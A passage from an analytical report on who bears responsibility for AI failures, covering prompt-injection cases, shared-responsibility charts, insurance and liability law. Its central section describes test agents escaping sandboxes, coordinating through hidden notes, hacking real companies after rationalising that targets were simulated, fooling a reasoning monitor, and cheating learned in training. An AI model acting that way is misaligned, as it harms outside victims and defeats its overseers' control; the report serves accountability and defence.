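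OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, for example by limiting them to a list of permitted commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", according to OX and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX adds that Anthropic considered this way of starting tools a secure default and developers responsible for checking what reached it. This is OX's summary, and Anthropic may have given fuller reasons.

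Anthropic's position is reasonable but incomplete. A function for starting programs has to start programs, and only the developer knows which ones the product needs. Outsiders could also attack four of the ten affected products on OX's list without logging in, which is a failure by those products' developers. OX's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper estimate of exposure, not a count of break-ins, and OX sells a product that detects the problem.

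OX's best evidence is that so many unrelated teams made the same mistake. It reports more than 30 disclosures, yet marks only three of the ten products on its list as patched. A change to the official kits would have reached every developer who installed the new version. The change would probably also have broken tools that start unusual programs, but Anthropic could have turned the restriction on by default and let developers turn it off, as Amazon eventually did with public buckets.

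The two outcomes differ partly because Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers. Anthropic does not run the products built with its kits, so other companies would have had to install even a perfect fix. That explains why Anthropic could not solve the whole problem, but it does little to justify leaving the default unchanged.

Other vendors have also rejected such reports. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, says that AI vendors almost universally told the company's researchers that flaws outside the model, including prompt injections, were "out of scope" of their security programs. The piece does not name the vendors, so readers cannot check how typical they were.

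### Where the responsibility charts put an injection

Cloud providers and industry groups have extended the shared responsibility model to AI. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants to use AI to screen job applications. It could build its own tool on a model rented from a cloud provider, or buy a finished assistant such as Copilot.

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform is the model and the machinery that runs it. The application is the program that staff use, including its connections to data. Usage covers who may use the application and with what information. Microsoft says in an e-book that a shop that buys Copilot is responsible only for usage, while a shop that builds on Microsoft's hosted models also has to secure the application. Microsoft also says that the platform and the application each need a safety system, and that the application's should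 inspect the content sent to the model. Microsoft is responsible for both systems in Copilot, which is consistent with how it handled EchoLeak. A shop that builds its own tool is responsible for checking CVs for hidden lines.

Amazon puts the duty on the customer more bluntly. AWS's *Prompt injection security*, which covers Bedrock, its service for building on hosted models, says that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares the problem to SQL injection, where Amazon supplies a secure database and customers write safe commands for it. David C rejects this comparison. Bedrock customers have no equivalent of the complete remedy available to Amazon's database customers. Amazon advises them to remove special characters from the input, but the candidate's hidden line could be ordinary English. It also offers filters and a screening step in which a model judges whether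 the input is safe, but customers have to switch these on.

The Cloud Security Alliance published a proposal for dividing responsibility, Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*. For finished software, Manral makes the provider responsible for the model but leaves "a lot of the prompt filtering" to the customer, even though the customer cannot see the model or how the software feeds it documents. Under that division, customers would have been responsible for a good part of EchoLeak, although only Microsoft could change the filters that failed. Manral offered the proposal as early terminology, two years before EchoLeak.

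The most detailed division is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. It works through a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform is accountable for isolation that limits the damage.
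- The application's developer is accountable for filters and for controls on the data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding which of it the chatbot may use, and responding to the incident.

This is better than looking for a single culprit, since each party had a separate chance to prevent the leak or limit it. But CoSAI also wants exactly one accountable party for each component, and its own chart breaks that rule where it matters most. When a customer builds on a hosted platform, the chart marks responsibility as "shared" for the documents that a program retrieves and passes to the model. A stranger's text usually reaches the model through those documents.

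| Who divides the work | The shop builds a tool on a hosted model | The shop buys a finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The shop inspects what reaches the model; Microsoft also filters at the platform | Microsoft does both; the shop manages access and its data |
| AWS | The shop prevents injection | Outside the scope of its Bedrock guidance |
| Manral | The provider supplies some controls on prompts; the shop handles the rest | The shop does much of the filtering |
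| CoSAI | Responsibility for retrieved documents is shared | The assistant's developer is responsible for retrieved documents |

Most of these charts assign responsibility for a successful injection mainly to the application layer, because it contains the filters and data connections, but the weakness itself is in the model. Of the four, only CoSAI plainly makes the model provider accountable for that weakness. Since nobody knows how to remove it, the provider's duty may amount to reducing it and describing it honestly. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failing any of these duties to law and contracts.

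### What the customer controls

The vendors' best argument is that an injection can do only as much harm as the assistant's permissions allow, and the customer sets those. If the recruiter's tool can only return a score, the worst result is an interview for an unsuitable candidate. If it can also open every applicant's file and send email, one CV could expose thousands of people. Microsoft (2026) says it repeatedly sees organisations share agents too broadly, leave them open to people who have not logged in, or give them too many privileges.

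In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, an anonymous respondent with experience on the deployer's side made the same case as the vendors. The respondent held the deployer primarily responsible for privacy and security because it chooses the vendors, sets their terms and has the direct relationship with the people whose data is at risk. "Responsibility should track control over exposure," the respondent wrote, while giving the model and infrastructure companies secondary duties.

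That is a good principle, but it does not always make the customer responsible. In the EchoLeak case, employers controlled which files their staff could open, while Microsoft controlled how Copilot mixed outside email with those files and how data could leave through its answers. Even if an employer had given each employee access only to the files they needed for work, those files would still have been exposed.

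No customer setting removes the weakness either. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection, which arrives in a document or message, is inevitable, and to design systems that contain it. A customer can limit what an attacker could reach, but an assistant has to read email to answer questions about it. Holding users responsible for access they knowingly gave, which seemed fair for the deletions by coding agents, therefore does not settle these cases. Vendors should be responsible for what the product does with a stranger's text within the access it needs to work.

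### Proposals for a better division

Security Boulevard's opinion piece proposes applying the cloud model to AI, because the cloud industry "already solved this problem conceptually". The Snowflake litigation suggests otherwise, since the court has yet to settle what the model requires. More usefully, the piece would require vendors of AI browsers, assistants and other products that accept add-ons to enforce isolation and permissions, and customers to vet what they install.

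CoSAI would also shift responsibility as agents become more independent. When a person starts each action, the user's organisation is accountable for it. When an agent works under approvals or supervision, the application's developer becomes accountable for its behaviour, and for the most independent agents the maker of the agent platform shares that accountability. This fits the way people use agents better than a fixed division of responsibility does. Taken literally, though, the scheme would let a customer move blame to the vendor by switching off approvals. CoSAI partly guards against this by keeping the customer accountable for the limits on what the agent may do.

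*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) starts from what developers and users can be expected to know. In 2025 the IBM researchers attacked two commercial agent products, with permission. One was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub when a project's owner tagged the report. Its developers told the researchers that anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the researchers could put instructions in a report that the agent could read and that did not appear on the web page, so the owner was consenting to something they could not see.

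The second product let users build their own chatbots. Its designers had imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. In both products, the researchers used the agent to get into the machines that ran it. Two tests are too few to show how common this is, but both products came from companies with formal reviews, and both teams had left difficult security decisions to people who knew less than they did.

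Eykholt and colleagues conclude that these systems now require more expertise than typical developers or users have. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections rather than just tell developers to build securely. One example is a hardened sandbox, an isolated space for running an agent's code, that a developer can add with a simple call. As with a safe default on a storage bucket, one competent team does the work once for everybody.

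A good sandbox would have contained much of what the researchers did. It would have helped less against EchoLeak, because Copilot was reading mail it was supposed to read and the data left by a route that Microsoft's safeguards permitted. David C favours a stricter rule for such cases, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. The rule came out of an online discussion between two developers. Under it, Copilot could summarise a stranger's email but could not open the company's files while doing so. Many customers want an assistant because it can combine the two, and they would lose some of that ability. Microsoft could build the rule into Copilot, but a customer can only approximate it by keeping outside mail away from the assistant.

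## AI test agents that broke into real companies, 2026

In July 2026, the AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Unlike prompt injections, these break-ins did not involve an outsider planting text, and nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. Each laboratory had both trained and deployed its models, so the usual split between model provider and deployer did not apply.

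*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also lists Meta and Google among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are much better documented.

### Why the models ran without safeguards

AI labs test how well a new model can hack so they know what protection it needs before release. In a common test, called capture the flag, the model works inside a sandbox on a fictional scenario in which it must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

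Released models come with filters that block most attempts to use them for attacks. Both laboratories left these filters out of the tests to measure the most a model could do. The sandbox was therefore almost the only thing protecting everyone else from an agent instructed to break into computers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the order of events:

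1. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. The service had internet access and the sandboxes did not, but some agents found a way through it.
2. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI closed one weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the notes, then resumed the tests.
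3. By 8 July, agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet again. They used flaws in the service that nobody had known about.
4. Some agents went looking for the answers to their test online and tried Hugging Face. From 10 to 12 July they broke into its systems, using credentials that its users had exposed and more unknown flaws.
5. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

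A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's main models, also took part. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and copied some private test material to a public page. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

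### Anthropic's models and the open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during those runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026.

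All four happened in tests that Irregular, a security company, had built for Anthropic. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Claude got in using basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
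|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from a live system | Wrote that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published booby-trapped software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's stolen credentials | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then argued that it was not |
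| A research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

### What a configuration error explains

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is the model itself behaving in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic said Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had got past a barrier.

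The difference is real, because getting past OpenAI's barrier took skill and persistence, and OpenAI's agents had less reason to think their actions were allowed. While planning the attack on Hugging Face, one of them wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Claude was relying on a false statement from Anthropic, and such tests often contain realistic details, so it was reasonable at first for Claude to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

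A configuration error let Claude reach the internet, but it does not explain what Claude did there. All the models had received the same false statement, but only one stopped. The scenarios also differed, and Anthropic warned in July that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. It still called the newest model's decision to stop one reason for cautious optimism.

Anthropic then tested this by rerunning the models from points in the original records, sometimes with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop originally may have been luck.

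These results changed Anthropic's explanation. It now says that the models showed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. The PocketOS agent's confession is similarly weak evidence of what that agent believed.

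The change matters for blame because an open connection could be Irregular's fault, but Irregular did not train Claude. Anthropic also wrote the instructions and never specified in them which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if it had been told.

OpenAI also broadened its explanation. In July it stressed that the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had found an unknown flaw. In August it added that training had rewarded a growing amount of complex cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

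The two cases therefore look more alike than they did in July. OpenAI's sandbox had an ordinary design weakness, a route to a service with internet access, and Anthropic's models had a problem that network settings did not cause. OpenAI's case was still worse in one respect, because its agents shared their discoveries and worked together, while Anthropic found no coordination among its own agents.

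Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models through it. None attacked, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. These results warrant some caution because Anthropic was testing its own models on a rival's failure, and particularly because models can recognise a simulation. But they support OpenAI's view that rewarding models for cheating contributed to the real attack.

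### Who noticed, and who had the records

Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and was already containing them when OpenAI contacted it. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the notes, but the on-call staff decided not to stop the test (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The leaders who handled the July crash did not know what the notes meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

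Nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins until the review. The January break-in came to light in August, when staff were gathering records for an outside investigator. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported that none of the three had detected anything, although Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

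Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to tell the victims, and it published its findings on 30 July.

Most victims depended on records that only the other side held, as with Microsoft's stolen signing key. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

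Even complete records can mislead the monitors that read them. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a program that uses a model to look for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the target as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors that read models' reasoning, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, the Anthropic result suggests that such monitors need testing against reasoning that sounds innocent.

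Both laboratories brought in METR, the non-profit that had an access key stolen in March. METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own report on the OpenAI models' behaviour in August. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. This is a better check than Microsoft's customers had in 2023, although METR got its access by agreement with the companies it was examining.

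### Who took the blame and who changed

Both the press and the AI labs mostly blamed the labs. OpenAI wrote that its incident "should never have occurred". Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it also mentioned its partner's part in the misunderstanding.

Irregular's share of the blame is less clear. Nolan went further than Anthropic by attributing the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic said that either company could have checked the connection beforehand or read the logs more carefully. Irregular told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" and was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). In its public statement, quoted by Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Irregular called for closer cooperation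 and did not discuss fault.

Anthropic is in a similar position to Verizon, whose contractor NICE left a cloud storage bucket publicly accessible. But the case for blaming Anthropic is stronger, because it supplied the model as well as hiring the contractor.

Unlike in the cloud cases, few people seem to have blamed the victims, even though some had weak passwords and some of Hugging Face's users had exposed their credentials. After the Snowflake thefts, much of the blame fell on customers for similar lapses. In 2026 the intruder had a well-known owner who had admitted what happened, so there was less reason to argue about who should have prevented the break-in.

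As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have paid a penalty or compensation. The contract between Anthropic and Irregular is not public. The victims had not agreed to any test, so an AI lab could hardly rely on the kind of terms that make cloud customers responsible for their own settings.

Both laboratories changed their practices:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Part of the training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold in late August | All its hacking tests, from 23 July |
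| Containment | More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | Hardened test systems, and requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual filters |
| Monitoring | Monitors on tests and training in which its stronger models use tools; staff should pause a run within 30 minutes unless they can rule out a severe alert | Live monitors that can block attempts to leave a sandbox |
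| Training | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible | Fewer training tasks that reward cheating, and more that teach models to accept failure |

These changes came within weeks, far faster than most changes to cloud defaults. The laboratories controlled both the models and the tests, and the changes did not risk breaking customers' programs. They did slow research, which OpenAI described as a significant cost.

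In September, OpenAI said that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, and that agents had downloaded non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The images came from OpenAI's training data.

### Can the agent be to blame?

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected blaming the agents. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, called this the clearest message yet from the Trump administration on liability for agents. Ferguson also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone,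 according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

One of Ferguson's arguments is weaker than the conclusion it supports. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports Ferguson as saying that when companies claimed an AI system had escaped human control, records later showed it had done what it was told. OpenAI's records don't quite fit that claim. OpenAI told its agents to solve an exercise, and some of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside it. Other agents saw these notes and refused to join in.

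OpenAI can be responsible for the break-in without having ordered it. It trained the model, left out the filters, built the sandbox and kept the test going after the first warnings. Anthropic made similar choices, and its instructions contained a false statement about the internet connection. An agent cannot pay a fine or redesign a sandbox, so blaming it would not usefully answer the second, third and fifth questions.

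Brinsa points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The Milwaukee Sun described this as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC mainly protects consumers, so the ChatGPT images may give it an easier case than the attack on Hugging Face, where the direct victim was a company.

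Criminal law fits these cases badly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that somebody gained access intentionally, and nobody at either laboratory had asked for a break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would make them read like a criminal indictment. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybercrime unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands.

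Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed in part, telling Johnson that only the first company could claim not to have known that its models might do this. That seems right, though knowing that a test is risky is not the same as intending a break-in. Kajunju's point also makes the July disclosures important for any later case, because every laboratory has now been warned.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The White House preferred lawsuits under existing law to new rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

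## Contracts, insurance and liability law for AI

Congress is considering bills on rogue agents, but for now contracts, insurance policies and existing law determine who bears the cost when an AI system causes a loss. The contract usually comes first, because a company that builds on a foundation model normally accepts the provider's standard terms when it signs up.

### What the standard terms promise

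The AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, turns the shared responsibility model into a legal duty. Customers are responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. They must configure the services properly, protect their accounts and back up their data. They may share private keys only with agents and subcontractors who work for them. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help" customers secure their data.

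Model providers make customers responsible for evaluating output, a duty that a storage service hardly needs to impose because it returns the files customers put in it. A model can return a false answer even when every setting is right. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for judging whether the output suits their purpose, and whether a person should review it, before they use it or pass it on. Customers must also warn their own users that factual statements in the output may be false. OpenAI's business terms also make customers responsible for evaluating the output.

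All three companies cap what they owe if something goes wrong. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's cap, which closely resembles the other two.

| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's main task | Configure, secure and back up | Check output before using or sharing it | Check output for accuracy and fitness |
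| The most the provider normally owes | 12 months' fees for the service that caused the loss | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| Outsiders' claims the provider will defend | That AWS's services infringe intellectual property | That paid use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property | That output infringes intellectual property |

AWS and Anthropic also exclude lost profits, and AWS excludes the value of the customer's data. A customer running on free credits, as METR was when a thief used its key, would have paid no fees on which to base a cap. The law also sets some limits. In September 2025 AWS added references to those limits, with further revisions for customers in the EU, according to its *Recent Changes*.

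The caps do not apply to indemnities, which are promises to defend someone against an outsider's claim and pay if the claim succeeds. Anthropic's copyright indemnity is therefore worth far more to a customer than the rest of the contract. But it does not cover claims that arise from the customer's inputs, the customer's changes to the output, or combining the output with other companies' technology. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend its indemnity for enterprise customers to cover output. In October 2026 OpenAI excluded a new feature that generates voices, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

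Providers have good reason to accept this risk, since they know what they trained the model on and their customers cannot check. Customers also cannot check how easily a hidden instruction will mislead the model, yet CSIS points out that the providers' indemnities do not cover cyberattacks, discrimination, defamation, injury or harmful acts by agents.

Customers also indemnify providers. AWS's customers must cover AWS, without a cap, against outsiders' claims about their use of its services. If shoppers sued AWS over a leak from a shop's account, the shop could end up paying AWS's lawyers as well as its own. Anthropic's customers must cover it only against claims about their data or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

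### A $275,000 loss on a $12,000 contract

Suppose the shop pays a model provider $1,000 a month for an agent that sets its prices, on terms like Anthropic's.

1. Before a sale, the agent misreads a spreadsheet and prices a coat at $50 less than the shop paid for it. The shop sells 4,000 coats overnight and loses $200,000.
2. The shop closes its website for a weekend to check the other prices, and misses out on $60,000 in profit.
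3. It pays a specialist $15,000 to find the error and correct the records.

The shop lost $275,000 but could recover at most $12,000, the amount of its yearly fee, and will probably recover nothing. It would have to show that the provider had broken a promise, but the provider supplied the service "as is", and the shop had agreed to check the output. If a publisher had instead sued the shop for $275,000 over text that the model wrote for the shop's catalogue, the provider would probably have had to defend the claim and pay any damages.

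The provider has a reasonable defence. It does not know what a coat costs, and the shop could have set a minimum price that no agent could override. A provider that covered every customer's trading losses would also have to charge much more than $1,000 a month.

But the duty to check output depends on somebody reading it before it takes effect, and this agent's output is the price change itself. ConductAtlas reports that since September 2026, OpenAI's terms for its personal agents, called Dots, have required users to supervise them by giving clear instructions, setting limits and monitoring what the agent does. Users are also liable for the transactions it makes for them. Setting a spending limit is easy, but people mostly use such an agent to avoid watching each purchase.

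CSIS reports that even large customers often accept contract terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies offer the most capable models.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The shop may hope that its insurer will cover losses the provider won't pay for. Most business policies predate generative AI and neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. A payout would therefore depend on wording written for other risks.

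Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. AIUC insures agents, so it benefits from alarm about their risks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

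Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity, often by excluding AI from cover. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* (Tom's Hardware) cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to approve exclusions. Berkley's proposed wording removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

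Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes policy language for much of the US market, wrote a standard exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites.

An approved exclusion may not appear in any policy. AIG said it had no current plans to use its own, and CSIS expected the main change at the next round of renewals. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally was warning that many companies had lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so she too has a commercial interest in the warning. Courts have not yet settled how far the exclusions reach, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk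 and Startups Rush In*.

A chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS treats the chart as evidence that insurers are withdrawing. But many of those combinations would probably not be covered even if AI weren't involved, since a company doesn't expect its fire policy to cover a patent dispute.

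Some insurers moved in the other direction and wrote policies specifically for AI:

- Munich Re's aiSure pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate.
- Armilla AI covers failures such as false output, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer.
- CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

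These policies would suit the shop with the mispriced coats, if it could afford one and its agent passed the insurer's checks. An insurer can check a system more easily when the customer built it. AXA XL's 2024 add-on to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not companies that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT.

AI insurance is hard to price because there are few past claims and they vary so much in size. CSIS lists AI losses ranging from C$812 to $1.5 billion. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, since ordinary insurance relies on most customers not having losses at the same time.

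### After the test agents broke out

The July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents raised a question about cyber policies, which usually pay after a security event such as an intrusion. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives the example of a company that lets an agent look for weaknesses in its network. The agent exploits one, moves through the systems and exposes private data. The company has suffered a loss, but no hacker was involved and the agent's initial access may have been authorised.

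Claims Journal reported that most insurers were clarifying how cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said the policy still covers the loss if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Other insurers were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many customers at once. Some may not count a costly decision by an agent working as designed as a cyber event, which could leave the loss uncovered.

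CSIS describes the reaction more bleakly, as "once again exclusion". This is partly because it looks mainly at general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders, while the Reuters report is about cyber insurance. CSIS's main example is also not a reaction to the break-ins. On 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Verisk's subsidiary confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

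By October, insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that escape control, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Chinese by Sina (*英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔*, 2026). Insurers feared lawsuits against executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which could trigger directors' and officers' insurance. This insurance pays when somebody sues a company's leaders personally.

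The laboratories cannot buy enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in late 2025, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, states that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, rising costs for executives' cover, and a copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

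Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no contractual cap limits what it could claim, but it also had no promises to enforce. A victim without a contract has to rely on goodwill or sue. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Like the FTC's chairman, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats agents as tools whose owners are responsible for what the agents do. It is still unsettled which company counts as the owner, but courts have started to decide this in cases where nobody had chosen a wrong setting.

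In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page with the policy. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

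Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, observing that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site over another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

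*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is over, and as a tribunal decision it does not bind other courts. It may not concern generative AI, because the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it fits AI output well. A deployer that uses a model to communicate with the public is responsible for what the model writes. Whoever supplied the chatbot was not involved in the case, and under standard terms like those above, Air Canada would have struggled to recover the cost from them.

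### Workday's screening tools

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the supplier can be liable too. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

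Workday argues that it supplies the tool while employers set the criteria and decide whom to hire, which resembles the shared responsibility model. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to continue. She reasoned that if employers had handed part of the hiring decision to Workday, it could be acting on their behalf as their legal agent, and US discrimination law covers employers' agents. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that itself recommends some applicants and rejects others. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did the latter.

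In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The group could be very large, because Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In 2026 CSIS still described the case as a live test, but it wrongly called Workday a deployer. The deployers are the employers. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the tools discriminated.

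Mobley signed no contract capping what Workday might owe for discrimination caused by its tools. If the agency argument succeeds, the supplier and the employer could both be liable for the same rejection. That would give suppliers a reason to test their tools for bias, which an employer with a few hundred applicants can hardly do.

### Chatbots as defective products

Character.AI lets users talk with fictional characters played by a model. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the service heavily. She claimed the app was a defective product. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

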